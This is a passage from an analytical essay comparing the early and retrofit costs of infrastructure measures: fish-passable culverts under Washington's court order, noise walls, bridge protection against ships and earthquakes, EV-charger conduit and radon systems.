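Everything above depends on the extra costs of 10 and 21 percent, and estimates of such costs can be far off. In *Flood Effects on Road–Stream Crossing Infrastructure*, Gillespie, Unthank and colleagues compared costs on forest roads in Vermont. Before construction, planners expected stream simulation to add 24 to 61 percent to the cost at five sites. The Forest Service built three of these crossings, and the actual increases were 9, 12 and 22 percent.

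| Vermont site | Expected increase | Actual increase | Multiple from the forecast | Multiple from the actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingo Road | 53% | 22% | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Goshen Brook | 61% | 12% | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Hale Brook | 24% | 9% | 5.1 | 12.6 |

A planner who relied on the forecasts would have seen a much weaker case for the stream-simulation culvert. But the figures for the actual increases may be too low, because they compare that culvert's real price with an estimate for a traditional one, which nobody built. If that estimate was also too high, the true increase was larger and the multiple was smaller.

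Part of the extra money pays for benefits other than fish passage. Gillespie and colleagues expect steel culverts built with stream simulation to last 50 to 75 years, compared with a typical 25 to 50 for traditional ones, because the streambed protects the metal from moving gravel. The wider designs also do better in floods. When nine inches of rain fell on part of the Wisconsin forest in six hours in 2016, four of the nine traditional crossings in the study failed, compared with one of the 17 new ones. The samples are small, and the Minnesota study found no documented reduction in maintenance or erosion.

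One flood can cost far more than the difference in price between the two designs. When Tropical Storm Irene hit Vermont in 2011, water went over a traditional culvert on Churchville Road in Hancock and washed away more than 350 meters of road, causing at least $1.18 million in damage. At the three forest sites, the better design had added about $9,000 to $21,000, though larger town crossings would cost more to upgrade. In the decision rule, this kind of damage belongs in H, the harm that occurs before a retrofit.

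Floods also make it harder to upgrade culverts cheaply at the end of their lives. Many old pipes come out in an emergency, when access adds no cost but the budget may not cover a better design. After Irene, the federal disaster agency generally paid to restore a failed culvert to its earlier condition or to a modest standard, and a town that wanted something larger usually had to pay the difference. The agency would not replace the Churchville Road culvert because the pipe had survived, even though the road around it washed away. Waiting for normal replacement brings the multiple down to about 1, but only if someone is willing to pay the extra 21 then.

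An owner who doesn't want to wait can sometimes use a separable measure. The Minnesota researchers priced three additions to existing culverts: baffles inside the pipe, rock on its floor, and small dams that raise the water level. On average, these cost 10 to 15 percent of the culvert's price. If that price is comparable to the one used to calculate the 10 percent increase for stream simulation, the additions cost only 1 to 1.5 times as much as building in stream simulation. But they don't give fish the same protection. Gillespie and colleagues report that baffles and similar devices in narrow culverts were only partly successful even for the adult fish they targeted, and did not meet the needs of other species and younger fish.

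### Washington's court order

Washington State has to replace hundreds of structures built into its highways without waiting for the normal replacement cycle. State highways cross fish-bearing water in 4,037 places, and 2,074 of those crossings are known barriers to fish, most of them culverts, according to *Fish Passage Performance Report* (Kanzler, Keleher and colleagues, 2024).

Twenty-one tribes sued the state in 2001 over their treaty right to fish, and the federal government joined them. The judge ruled in their favor in 2007 and issued the order in 2013. According to a Washington State Legislature timeline, the state appealed, but the Supreme Court split 4–4 in June 2018, which left the order in place. The 2030 deadline covers 90 percent of the habitat behind the larger barriers. The rest, like the smaller barriers, can wait for normal replacement or another project. Like the decision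 rule, the order allows the cheaper timing where delay does less harm and requires early replacement where delay does more.

The estimated cost of fixing the culverts has risen repeatedly. *State told to fix fish-blocking culverts* (Le, 2015) reported a figure of $2.4 billion for more than 825 culverts. By 2019 the estimate was about $3.8 billion, and in 2023 the state raised it to between $7.3 billion and $7.8 billion, according to *The cost of removing fish passage barriers could double* (Makings, 2023). The earlier estimates used assumed costs that ignored the constraints at each site, while for the new ones an engineering firm priced specific projects. Inflation and a shortage of contractors also contributed to the increase.

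The state did the most cost-effective projects first (Reicher, 2024, *Removing Washington salmon barriers surges to $1M a day*). WSDOT expected its first $3.8 billion to open 80 percent of the habitat. The next 10 percent, about 100 culverts, could cost up to $4 billion more. That is up to about $400 million per percentage point of habitat, compared with less than $50 million before. A retrofit multiple estimated from the early projects would therefore be far too low for the later ones.

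The remaining sites include interstate highways and dense urban areas, where crews may have to build several bridges or move on-ramps. One project in Bellevue involves $110 million of new bridges to carry Interstate 90 and local traffic over a creek. Replacing each of the most expensive remaining culverts would cost $80 million to $240 million, according to OPB's *$5B culvert removal plan appears dead in Washington Legislature* (2025).

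### How the deadline affects the cost

A deadline shortens the time that streams stay blocked, but it also means that many culverts can't be replaced when doing so is cheapest. WSDOT fixes some barriers as part of larger highway projects and pays for the work from those projects' budgets. If one of those projects is delayed past 2030, the agency has to find other habitat to open in time. WSDOT told the legislature in 2024 that it often has to replace several culverts to make up for the one it lost.

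Hundreds of jobs with the same due date also compete for contractors and engineers, in a region with many other large projects. The season for work in streams is short, so manufacturers of concrete sections get their orders all at once. Collapsed culverts add more jobs, because the state typically has five years to replace each one with a culvert that fish can pass through. These emergency jobs usually open little habitat, but the money for them comes from the same program.

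Some of the rush was avoidable. In 2015, the state expected to have to fix 30 to 40 culverts a year. By June 2021 it had fixed 86, about 11 a year since the order. The legislature was slow to provide money, and little more than a decade was left when funding increased, as LaBoe (2024) wrote on WSDOT's blog. A steady program from 2013 could have spread the work over more construction seasons and coordinated more of it with other roadwork. WSDOT says that pausing projects for lack of money also raises their cost, because staff leave and crews miss the season for working in the stream.

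The agency has found that closing a road fully can make access cheaper. On State Route 96, a project that kept one lane open in each direction took two weeks. A similar project with the road fully closed took four days, and its traffic control cost a third as much. On State Route 516, the agency replaced a plan for two months of partial closures with a nine-day closure.

Nizam (2025), the director of WSDOT's environmental office, told legislators that by June 2025 the agency had corrected 176 of the culverts covered by the order and restored access to about 55 percent of the blocked habitat. He expected existing funds to bring that to 75 or 80 percent. The agency had asked for another $5 billion to reach 90 percent and deal with new and failing barriers. The legislature approved $1.1 billion, bringing the program's total to $5.2 billion, according to FISHBIO's *WA lawmakers approve $1.1B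 for salmon habitat restoration*. The state has acknowledged in court that it can't meet the 2030 deadline, and in 2025 it agreed with the tribes to try mediation over the schedule and scope.

Construction has continued in 2026. In April, Construction Equipment Guide's *Crews Complete Fish Movement Barrier Work On U.S. 101* (2026) reported the end of a $144.8 million project at six sites, or about $24 million per site. Removing four barriers on State Route 16 will cost an estimated $120 million to $140 million, according to Seattle DJC's *$140M job to remove culverts*. WSDOT's *I-5/Secret Creek* (2024) gives a budget of $57.5 million for three steel arches near Stanwood, each 68 feet wide, which are due for completion this December.

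### How much of the bill is the price of being late?

The $7.8 billion overstates the extra cost of adding fish passage later. WSDOT usually replaces a culvert with a bridge over a rebuilt streambed, according to The Spokesman-Review, and a bridge would also have been expensive when the highway was built.

The Wisconsin proportions give a rough idea of how much more a bridge costs to add later. If a bridge costs $10 million, 4.79 times the price of a traditional culvert, the culvert would have cost about $2.1 million, and building the bridge at the start would have added $7.9 million. If working around traffic adds $5 million to the retrofit (an invented figure), the later cost is $15 million, or 1.9 times the extra cost at the start.

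If the retrofit came 50 years after the road was built, its $15 million cost would have been worth $5.6 million when the road was new at a 2 percent discount rate, or $1.3 million at 5 percent. Both are less than $7.9 million, so leaving out the bridge was cheaper, counting only the agency's own money. At 2 percent, building the bridge with the road would have been cheaper only if access for the retrofit cost more than $11 million, which is plausible under an interstate but not on a quiet road. For smaller culverts, the result depends on the discount rate. With the Wisconsin figures, the 121 spent after 50 years is worth 45 at 2 percent, more than the 21 it would have cost to build in, but only about 11 at 5 percent.

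For many of the larger crossings, then, the case for building in fish passage early depends mainly on the benefit to fish, which is hard to measure. Reicher found that surveyors counted 834 fish upstream of 84 completed projects over about a decade, 495 of them at a single site. In more than half the surveys, they found none. WSDOT reports a better result for its recent projects, with fish spawning upstream of over half of them. Surveyors check each site only once or twice after construction, so they can miss fish that return years later.

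Other barriers on the same streams reduce the benefit. For every culvert that WSDOT fixes, an average of nine others upstream and two downstream partly or fully block fish, and most belong to someone else. A third of a mile above the new bridges in Bellevue, for example, salmon will reach two pipes that hang five feet above the streambed. The court order still counts the habitat beyond such barriers. The tribes accept this because the highway culvert is usually the most expensive barrier on a stream to fix, and they expect its removal to encourage other owners to act. Their lawyers also showed that many of the other barriers block only some fish.

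The same problem would have affected fish passage built in from the start. A perfect culvert under a 1960 highway would have done little for salmon if a pipe downstream kept them out, although it would have removed an excuse for leaving the pipe there.

### What highway engineers could have known

Anyone designing a highway in Washington after 1950 could have known that fish had to get through. WSDOT's explanation that most of its old culverts predate a full understanding of what fish need is therefore only partly a defense. Martinez (2013), the federal judge in *United States of America v. State of Washington*, found that the state passed laws against blocking fish as early as 1881. In 1949 the state's fisheries department identified culverts as a cause of lost spawning grounds, and in 1950 the attorney general confirmed that the law on fish passage applied to highway culverts.

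Engineers were much less sure how to design a culvert that fish could pass through. Before the 1970s, they designed culverts to carry floodwater, with little or no concern for fish. Over the next two decades, they added baffles and weirs for adult fish. Washington's wildlife department began developing stream simulation only in the 1990s. Even later, the state still used standards for six-inch adult trout to design culverts for young salmon, which are weaker swimmers.

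In the decision rule's terms, the chance that fish passage would prove necessary (p) was high by 1950, but the chance of choosing the right culvert design (q) stayed low for another 40 years. An engineer who paid for fish passage in 1975 might well have installed baffles that the state would now have to remove. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, the State of Washington (2018) argued that this had happened on a large scale. It said that the federal government had told it for decades how to design culverts, then sued because those culverts violated the treaties. The lower courts rejected this defense, but it illustrates how official guidance can lead many builders to adopt the same wrong design early on.

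When most of the highways were built, the only safe choice was a bridge that left the streambed alone, which engineers could design without knowing how fast a young salmon can swim. But a bridge would have cost several times as much as a pipe, and highway agencies had thousands of streams to cross. Culverts that pass nearly all fish and cost only 10 or 20 percent more became available later. The wildlife department published its design manual in 2003, so the state can't blame the lack of an affordable design for a blocked stream under a newer road.

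## Noise walls and bridge protection, before and after construction

A noise wall is a separable measure, so it should be much easier to add late than a culvert. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) records when states built their walls relative to the road, so national prices are available for both early and late walls. A Type I wall is part of a project that builds a new highway or substantially alters an old one, for example by adding lanes. A Type II wall is a retrofit along an existing highway.

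By the end of 2010, states had spent about $3.5 billion on 1,938 miles of Type I walls, which are built with a road project, and about $1.19 billion on Type II walls, which are retrofitted, according to FHWA's *Summary of Noise Barriers Constructed by December 31, 2010* (2012). FHWA's *Type I and Type II Noise Barrier Construction By Year* (2012) lists 533 miles of Type II walls. A mile of Type II wall therefore cost about 1.24 times as much as a mile of Type I wall.

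Inflation doesn't explain the gap, because both totals are in 2010 dollars. FHWA labels the Type II figure that way in *Type II Noise Barrier Construction by State by Total Barrier Area* (2012). The Type I figure must be in 2010 dollars too, since all walls other than Type II cost only about $3.2 billion before adjusting for inflation.

FHWA's later inventory, which runs to 2022, gives the area of each type, so prices can be compared per square foot. This removes the effect of differences in height and shrinks the gap to about 10 percent.

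| Inventory | Type I | Type II | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2010, per mile (2010 dollars) | $1.81 million | $2.23 million | 1.24 |
| To 2022, per square foot (2022 dollars) | $36.50 | $40.29 | 1.10 |

As with stormwater basins, these ratios are close to retrofit multiples. They are far below the ratio of 5.8 or more for a Wisconsin culvert, and below the range of 1.5 to 6 for stormwater devices, which often need changes to the drains.

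### How far to trust the noise-wall ratio

The inventory compares different walls in different places, and some of the resulting cost differences are much larger than the one between building walls early and adding them later. Type II walls cost about $15 per square foot in Utah and $80 in Massachusetts, and California has a third of the total Type II wall area. An earth bank costs about $12 per square foot and precast concrete about $43, according to FHWA's *Noise Barrier Graphs*. FHWA also reports that walls mounted on bridges and other structures cost $66 per square foot, compared with $43 for walls on the ground.

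Some walls also have an area in the inventory but no cost, which makes that type of wall look cheaper. When one contractor designs and builds a whole road, the state may never see a separate price for the wall. States have revised their old records as well. Minnesota had 3.1 million square feet of Type II walls in the 2010 tables but has none in the 2022 tables. FHWA's *Summary of Noise Barriers Constructed by December 31, 2022* (2023) warns that figures for earlier years may not match those in previous editions.

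The definition of Type I probably makes the ratio too low. A state that widens a 1960s highway and puts up walls for people who have lived beside it for decades records those walls as Type I. The walls are late for the residents, but they share crews and lane closures with the other roadwork. The ratio therefore partly compares two kinds of late wall. A wall built on open land along with a new highway might be cheaper than either. States may also have retrofitted their easiest sites first, which would lower the ratio further.

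Even a true multiple of 1.5 would be low. If the need and the design are certain and noise does no harm in the meantime, the decision rule with a 5 percent discount rate and a multiple of 1.24 favors building early only when the retrofit would come within about four years. With a multiple of 1.10, the limit is two years. An agency that waits 20 years therefore saves money, and the case for an early wall depends on its value to the people who would otherwise live with the noise. At the 2010 prices, building early is worthwhile if a quieter mile is worth more than about $77,000 a year to them, or $770 per household if 100 homes benefit.

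A wall built early may also end up in the wrong place. States sometimes have to move noise walls when they widen old highways, and they have reported demolishing and replacing about 1.6 million square feet. That is only about half a percent of the national total, though FHWA expects it to grow.

### Protecting bridges from ships

Some of a bridge's protection against ships can be added after it is built. An owner can sink large cylinders filled with sand or concrete, called dolphins, into the riverbed to stop or deflect a ship before it reaches a pier. Traffic can keep using the bridge during the work. But the strength of the piers and their distance from the shipping channel are part of the bridge's design, and changing either later may mean building a new bridge.

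US standards for this protection came after a disaster. In 1980 the freighter *Summit Venture* hit a support of Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge and brought down 1,200 feet of the bridge, killing 35 people, according to AASHTO Journal's *NTSB Urges Risk Assessments for 68 U.S. Bridges*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked FHWA to develop standards for protecting piers. Eleven states and FHWA paid for the research, and in 1991 the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published a design guide. Since 1994, FHWA has required designers of new bridges to minimize the risk of collapse from a ship collision.

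The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977, long before the guide. The bridge standards of the time didn't mention ships, but the designers still put in four dolphins, each 28 feet across, and surrounded the two main piers with fenders of timber and crushable concrete. NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) describes a collision three years after the bridge opened. The *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering about 600 yards away and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship and was destroyed, but the pier had only minor surface damage. The owner rebuilt the fender to its original design.

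On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit the same pier without touching any of the dolphins. The ship was 984 feet long and about ten times as heavy as the *Blue Nagoya*. Part of the bridge fell into the river, and six members of a road crew died.

The 1977 protection was part of the bridge's original design and suited the ships of its day. Ships then grew, especially after the Panama Canal's expansion in 2016, while the dolphins stayed the same size. As a result, q in the decision rule fell over the life of the bridge. The protection still needed to be checked again later, even though it had been built in from the start.

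### What a calculation before the collapse would have shown

Knowing that the bridge fell makes almost any spending on protection look cheap. A fairer test uses only what the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA), could have worked out beforehand. The AASHTO guide gives a formula for the yearly chance that a ship will bring down a bridge:

*annual frequency of collapse = N × PA × PG × PC × PF*

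N is the number of ships passing each year, PA is the chance that one goes off course, and PG is the chance that it then hits a pier or span. PC is the chance that the impact causes a collapse. PF corrects for anything that might block the ship first, such as a dolphin or an island. The engineer repeats the calculation for each pier and each class of ship and adds the results. The guide's limit for the total is 0.001 collapses a year for a typical bridge and 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years, for a critical one.

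MDTA had never done the calculation for the Key Bridge, and no rule required it to. NTSB did it after the collapse, using recent ship traffic, and got 0.0029 collapses a year. That is almost 30 times the limit for a critical bridge, but still only one collapse in about 340 years. An official who saw the result in 2023 would have put the chance of a collapse over the next 30 years at about 8 percent, which means the bridge would most likely survive without any new protection.

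Whether protection was worth buying at those odds depends on what a collapse would cost. The table shows expected losses over 30 years at a 5 percent discount rate, calculated by multiplying NTSB's estimate of the yearly collapse risk by each of two official estimates of the cost of replacing the bridge.

| Official estimate for a new bridge | Expected loss per year | 30 years of losses, valued today |
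|---|---|---|
| $1.7–1.9 billion (2024) | $5.0–5.5 million | $76–85 million |
| $4.3–5.2 billion (2025) | $12.6–15.2 million | $193–233 million |

These figures are the most that perfect protection could save in replacement costs. They overstate the loss somewhat, because Maryland's new bridge will be larger and the old one would have needed replacing eventually. But they leave out the deaths, the blocked port and years of detours.

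In a comparable retrofit, the Delaware River and Bay Authority (DRBA) has just protected the Delaware Memorial Bridge with eight dolphins, each 80 feet across. DRBA gives the cost as $89 million, while the bridge's own page, *Ship Collision Protection System*, lists about $95 million. If the Key Bridge had needed something similar, the later estimate of its replacement cost would clearly have justified the retrofit. The earlier estimate would not quite have justified it alone, but would have with even a modest value added for lives and disruption.

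That conclusion assumes the new dolphins would have worked. The two main piers accounted for 98 percent of the Key Bridge's risk. New protection would have had to remove about 98 percent of the risk at those piers to get the whole bridge under the limit. A cheaper system that stopped half the dangerous ships would have been worth about half as much.

The same calculation leads to the opposite conclusion for a bridge that just meets the limit. At a yearly risk of 0.0001 and a replacement cost of $5.2 billion, expected losses over 30 years are only about $8 million, so spending $90 million on dolphins would be hard to defend on those grounds. It therefore makes sense to measure the risk first. MDTA paid $600,000 for an assessment of its Chesapeake Bay Bridge, according to CoastTV, a small fraction of the price of any physical protection.

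### Early and late prices for ship protection

The Bay Bridge assessment found that both spans, built in 1952 and 1973, fall short of the standard for new bridges, as gCaptain's *Chesapeake Bay Bridge Fails to Meet Modern Vessel Collision Standards* reports. MDTA plans to start installing up to 16 dolphins in spring 2027, at a cost most recently estimated at $175 million (MDTA 2026). If it builds all 16, each would cost about $11 million, close to the $11 million to $12 million per dolphin at the Delaware bridge.

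No agency has published early and late prices for the same dolphins at the same bridge. But barges have to bring in the steel and sand whether or not the bridge is already there, so the work is much the same. The multiple for adding a dolphin later is therefore probably closer to a noise wall's than to a culvert's. Owners can also take temporary measures that need no construction. For the Bay Bridge, MDTA considered slowing ships, limiting them to one-way traffic under the spans and improving communication with pilots.

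Engineers can build protection into a new bridge for less than it would cost to add later. The towers of the new Key Bridge will stand 1,665 feet apart, partly to meet current ship-collision guidelines, and its protective fenders will be larger than a football field, according to MDTA's *Maryland Transportation Authority Releases Updated Estimates for Cost Range and Schedule*. Steel piles more than 200 feet long will support both the foundations and the fenders, according to MDTA's *Progress Dashboard*. By October 2026, crews had driven 55 percent of the piles for the south tower and 26 percent for the north.

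This kind of protection is expensive even when it is designed in. MDTA says the preliminary estimate did not account for the full extent of the pier protection, which adds "a significant cost," but gives no separate figure for it. It also attributes the increase to higher material prices and taller towers. The total is still uncertain. In July 2026, state officials were defending the $5.2 billion estimate after rejecting their contractor's proposal as far too expensive, Thorpe (2026) reports in *Maryland DTA Defends $5.2B Estimate to Rebuild Baltimore's Key Bridge*.

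The new bridge is needed because the old one lacked adequate protection when a ship hit it. Its $5.2 billion cost, multiplied by the chance of a collapse, therefore belongs in H, the harm before a retrofit. It would be a mistake to divide that cost by the $90 million price of a set of dolphins and report a retrofit multiple of more than 50.

### Strengthening bridges against earthquakes

Earthquake resistance is more a part of a bridge's structure than ship protection is, because it depends on how the columns, joints and foundations carry the load. In a new concrete bridge, much of it comes from extra steel inside the columns, which lets them bend without breaking, and from wider ledges under the ends of each span. Workers place that steel before they pour the concrete. To strengthen an existing bridge, they have to dig around each column, wrap it in a steel jacket and sometimes enlarge the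 foundation.

After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 shook bridge spans off their supports, Caltrans began tying spans together with steel cables. This retrofit was cheap because crews only had to reach the joints, but like baffles in a culvert, it gave less protection, since it left weak columns as they were. Caltrans added cables to the Cypress Street Viaduct in Oakland in 1977, but the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 broke the frames that held up its upper deck, and 42 people died there.

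Suppose a bridge costs $20 million, earthquake-resistant design would add $1 million, and strengthening the bridge later would cost $4 million. The retrofit would cost only a fifth as much as the bridge but four times as much as the early design, so the retrofit multiple is 4. If the owner is certain to do the work in 40 years, the $4 million is worth about $570,000 today at a 5 percent discount rate. That is less than the $1 million for the early design, so waiting looks cheaper.

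But an earthquake may come first. If it would destroy the bridge without strengthening but not with it, building in the protection is worth the cost once the chance of such an earthquake exceeds about 1 in 800 a year. That threshold counts only the price of the bridge, not deaths or detours. Early protection is easily worth buying in a seismically active area, though an owner in a quiet one might reasonably leave it out.

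Sometimes a retrofit is so extensive that the owner might as well replace the structure. California replaced the eastern span of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge instead of strengthening it. The new span opened in 2013 and cost about $6.4 billion. As with the Key Bridge, only part of that cost is due to the original's inadequate protection, because the state also got a new span.

### Retrofits that nobody has to make

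The 1994 federal requirement covers only new bridges, so older ones are in effect grandfathered. AASHTO recommended in 1991, and again in 2009, that owners of older bridges calculate their risk too, but neither AASHTO nor FHWA can require it. Federal law lets FHWA require an assessment of how much weight a bridge can carry, but not of whether it would survive a ship collision.

After the Key Bridge fell, the NTSB identified 72 other bridges that opened before 1996, have piers in the water and at least 80 feet of clearance, and have enough large ships passing under them to create a measurable risk of a collision. The owners of only four had done a recent assessment and were reducing the risk or about to start. In March 2025, the NTSB urged the 30 owners of the other 68 to calculate the risk, and to plan improvements if it was above the limit.

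The list is of bridges whose owners had not checked their risk of collapse, so a bridge on it isn't necessarily dangerous. It includes the new Sunshine Skyway, which replaced the one that fell in 1980, because the replacement also predates the guide. The Mackinac Bridge in Michigan was on the list too, and in July 2026 its owner reported that a consultant had found the risk to be below the limit, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026). However, a Coast Guard report in September 2026 found that ports around the country remain vulnerable to a similar disaster, according to CBS News' *Coast Guard warns bigger ships pose risks to aging bridges*.

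Adding protection to an existing bridge can take decades, even when the owner is willing. DRBA started looking into ship protection for the Delaware Memorial Bridge in 1989 but didn't investigate designs and costs in earnest until 25 years later, according to Construction Digest. It applied for a federal grant in 2018 and finished the work in late 2025. DRBA could not have put the decision off if the bridge had been new. In *Construction Underway on New Bridge Collision Protection System*, the authority notes that a similar system would be required to build the bridge today.

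Noise walls follow the same pattern. BTS's *Highway Noise Barrier Construction* notes that Type II walls, which are retrofits, are not mandatory. In 1995 Congress restricted federal money for them, mainly to places where buildings predated any highway. By 2010, 46 states had built Type I walls, but only 26 had built a Type II wall. Retrofits made up 28 percent of the combined length of the two types before 1990, and about 5 percent of the combined area from 2020 to 2022. Some states may have finished their worst sites, so the decline doesn't prove that people who need walls are going without. But retrofits were never much more expensive than Type I walls, so price alone is unlikely to explain why so many states built none.

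California's earthquake program shows that owners can retrofit on a large scale when a government requires it. After 1989, the state funded a program to strengthen its bridges and listed the ones to fix, and Caltrans then strengthened more than 2,000 of them.

Being able to put off a retrofit also affects what an owner builds in the first place. In the invented culvert example, an owner who is certain to face the retrofit in 20 years, and knows which design is right, should spend the $100,000 at the start, because the later cost is worth about $377,000 today at 5 percent. If the owner sees only a one in four chance of ever having to retrofit, the expected cost falls to about $94,000, and leaving out fish passage becomes cheaper. The stream is no better off, since it stays blocked after year 20 in the three out of four cases where no retrofit is required.

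## Early and late safety measures in buildings, power plants and transit

A building code removes that choice for new buildings, because the owner must pay for a required measure at the start, even if no one would ever have demanded a retrofit. Officials who propose a new requirement usually estimate its cost, and sometimes also what owners would pay to do the same work later. Those estimates can be used to check whether the highway pattern holds elsewhere.

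### Wiring for electric-car chargers

In 2019, California's green building code required new offices, shops and other nonresidential buildings with at least ten parking spaces to prepare about 6 percent of those spaces for electric-car chargers. A prepared space doesn't need a charger yet, only a conduit (an empty pipe through which an electrician can later pull wires) and enough spare capacity in the building's electrical panel for a 40-amp circuit. Chargers don't protect people in the way a bridge fender does, although California wants more of them to reduce pollution from cars. But preparing spaces for them is a clear example of an embedded measure, and the costs of doing it early and late are both known.

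*EV Charging Infrastructure* (Waters 2019), an analysis for the California Air Resources Board, puts the cost of preparing a parking space for electric vehicle charging at $870 to $960 during construction. In an existing building, it costs about $7,000 per space if the owner prepares several at once, or $8,000 for a single space. Retrofitting therefore costs 7.3 to 9.2 times as much. The retrofit price mainly covers digging up the parking lot and upgrading the electrical supply. The two prices may not cover exactly the same work, because the first comes from a construction-cost handbook and the second is an average of several other sources.

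Other estimates are lower. USDN, a network of city sustainability officials, compared the costs of preparing a tenth of a building's parking spaces for EV charging during construction and afterward. Retrofitting cost almost seven times as much at a small shop, five times as much at a medium-sized office or school, and four times as much at a large office. For apartment buildings, Atlas Public Policy's *Cost Savings from EV-enabling Building Codes for Multifamily Housing* (2025) estimates that retrofitting costs three to five times as much.

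The estimates may disagree partly because they include different things. Waters estimates that a working charger costs $1,800 on top of a prepared space, and that adding everything to an unprepared space a year or so later costs $9,800. With the charger included in both totals, adding everything later costs only about 3.6 times as much as preparing the space early and adding a charger. The charger costs much the same whenever the owner buys it, so including it brings the multiple closer to 1.

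### What empty conduit saves

Laying conduit for electric vehicle chargers during construction is a make-ready provision. It works because the buried pipe is expensive to add later, while the chargers can be installed separately, so there is little reason to buy them before someone needs them.

Suppose a developer is building a parking lot and sees a 30 percent chance that a given space will need a charger in ten years. The table compares the developer's three choices, using Waters's prices and a 5 percent discount rate. It uses $915, the middle of the range, as the cost of preparing a space.

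| Choice during construction | Cost now | Cost in year 10 if a charger is needed | Expected cost, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $9,800 | $1,805 |
| Lay conduit and reserve panel capacity | $915 | $1,800 | $1,246 |
| Install a working charger | $2,715 | $0 | $2,715 |

Laying the conduit is the cheapest choice, even though most of it will stay empty. In a lot with 100 spaces, the developer spends $91,500 on preparation, and about $64,000 of that is lost on the 70 spaces that never get a charger. But preparing the other 30 avoids retrofits that would have cost about $147,000 in today's money, so the net saving is about $56,000.

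The 30 percent estimate comes from an audit of spaces that one company prepared under a legal settlement, and Waters warns that it may be too high for the state as a whole. If the chance is below about 19 percent, the developer should leave the conduit out. The same is true at 30 percent if the chargers won't be needed for 20 years, because the expected saving falls to about $905 per space, just under the cost of preparing it.

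Waters's proposal to raise the 2019 requirement from 6 to 10 percent of spaces would have cost builders an estimated $49 million to $66 million over about four years. Waters estimated that it would have avoided $396 million to $552 million in retrofits, assuming that owners would otherwise retrofit every extra space. If they would retrofit only 30 percent of those spaces, the avoided cost falls to between $119 million and $166 million. Before discounting, the change would then have saved about 2.5 times what it cost, instead of 8 times.

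Even 2.5 may be too high, because some owners who would pay $1,800 to add a charger to a prepared space would not pay $9,800 to add one to an unprepared space. Without the conduit, these owners would never have added a charger, so the conduit doesn't save them the extra $8,000 that a retrofit would have cost. They do benefit from getting a charger they wouldn't otherwise have had, but by less than $8,000.

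A make-ready rule can also require more capacity than a building will need. Two state agencies proposed to let builders skip the extra panel capacity if they installed an energy management system, which can share power among several cars. Waters objected that this would defeat the purpose of the rule, since the panel might be too small for the chargers. But if power sharing works well, the building needs less than the full 40 amps per space, and some of the early spending goes to capacity that nobody will use.

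New buildings add only about 1 percent to the total each year, so a rule covering only them would leave about 90 percent of nonresidential buildings unprepared in 2030. Waters therefore suggested also requiring preparation in existing parking lots when the owner repaves or adds spaces. An owner who is only upgrading the electrical supply would have to provide the panel capacity but not the conduit. Owners would then do each part of the job when access to it is nearly free, as with culverts that Washington replaces at the end of their lives.

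### Radon in houses

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from soil and rock into houses through cracks in the foundation. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. During construction, a builder can reduce the risk by sealing the floor and running a fanless vent pipe from the ground beneath it to the roof. In a finished house, a contractor has to put a pipe through the floor and use a fan to draw the gas out.

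EPA's *Radon-Resistant New Construction for Home Buyers*, which the agency has since archived, put the builder's cost for radon-resistant features at $250 to $750. EPA now says that the cost can vary widely but is typically less than that of fixing the house later. *Installing Radon-Resistant Features*, from the website SOS Radon, lists prices of $350 to $500 for a new house and $800 to $2,500 for an existing one. The late price is 2.3 times the early price at the low ends of these ranges and 5 times at the high ends. The site describes this as a saving of 128 to 400 percent, but those percentages are how much more the late version costs.

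The gap is smaller in the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Radon Resistant Construction*, where a retrofit costs about $1,200 and a passive system in a new house costs 50 to 70 percent as much, or $600 to $840. Retrofitting therefore costs only 1.4 to 2 times as much as building the system in.

The retrofit also costs money to run. Its fan uses electricity and can draw heated air out of the house, which together can cost $200 a year in a northern climate. Over 20 years at a 5 percent discount rate, that adds about $2,500 to the price of the retrofit and raises the multiple to between 4.4 and 6.2, provided the passive system works without a fan. If it doesn't, the owner can add one to the vent pipe at low cost, according to SOS Radon, and the pipe will have served as a make-ready provision.

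Not every house needs protection from radon, and a family can find out by testing the air soon after moving in. Any retrofit can therefore happen early, so discounting hardly matters and the decision depends mostly on the chance of a high reading. If a retrofit costs twice as much as putting in the pipe during construction, a builder who counts only installation costs should put in the pipe when that chance is above 50 percent. If a retrofit costs five times as much, the threshold is 20 percent. Where high readings are rare, testing every house and retrofitting the few that need it would be cheaper. But this works only if people test, whereas a passive system also protects a family that never thinks about radon. In the decision rule, that benefit is included in H, the harm before a retrofit.

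### Comparing the multiples

The table sets these cases beside two from the highway record.

| Measure | Early cost | Late cost | Multiple | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit and panel capacity, per parking space | $870–960 | $7,000–8,000 | 7.3–9.2 | Waters | Embedded |
| The same with a working charger | $2,670–2,760 | $9,800 | About 3.6 | Waters | Part embedded, part separable |
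| Radon system, per house | $350–500 | $800–2,500 | 2.3–5 | SOS Radon | Mostly embedded |
| Radon system, per house, without running costs | $600–840 | $1,200 | 1.4–2 | Wisconsin Department of Health Services | Mostly embedded |
| Fish-passable culvert (traditional culvert = 100) | 21 | At least 121 | At least 5.8 | US Forest Service | Embedded |
| Noise wall, per square foot | $36.50 | $40.29 | 1.10 | FHWA | Separable |

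Adding the measure late costs more in every row, and the separable measure has the lowest multiple. The embedded measures vary widely. A radon pipe is as much a part of the house as conduit is of a parking lot, but it is much cheaper to add later because a contractor has to cut only a hole in the floor, not a trench across a paved lot. The added cost depends on how much finished work the crew has to open and repair. As with culverts, a high multiple can also reflect a very low early price, and conduit adds only 1 to 4 percent to the cost of building a parking space.

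These are small measures, and most of the prices are official estimates or averages, not bills for the same building. We can learn little from them about expensive structural protection against floods, storms and earthquakes. Researchers have studied that protection on a much larger scale, but mostly to answer a different question.

### What $1 of disaster protection saves

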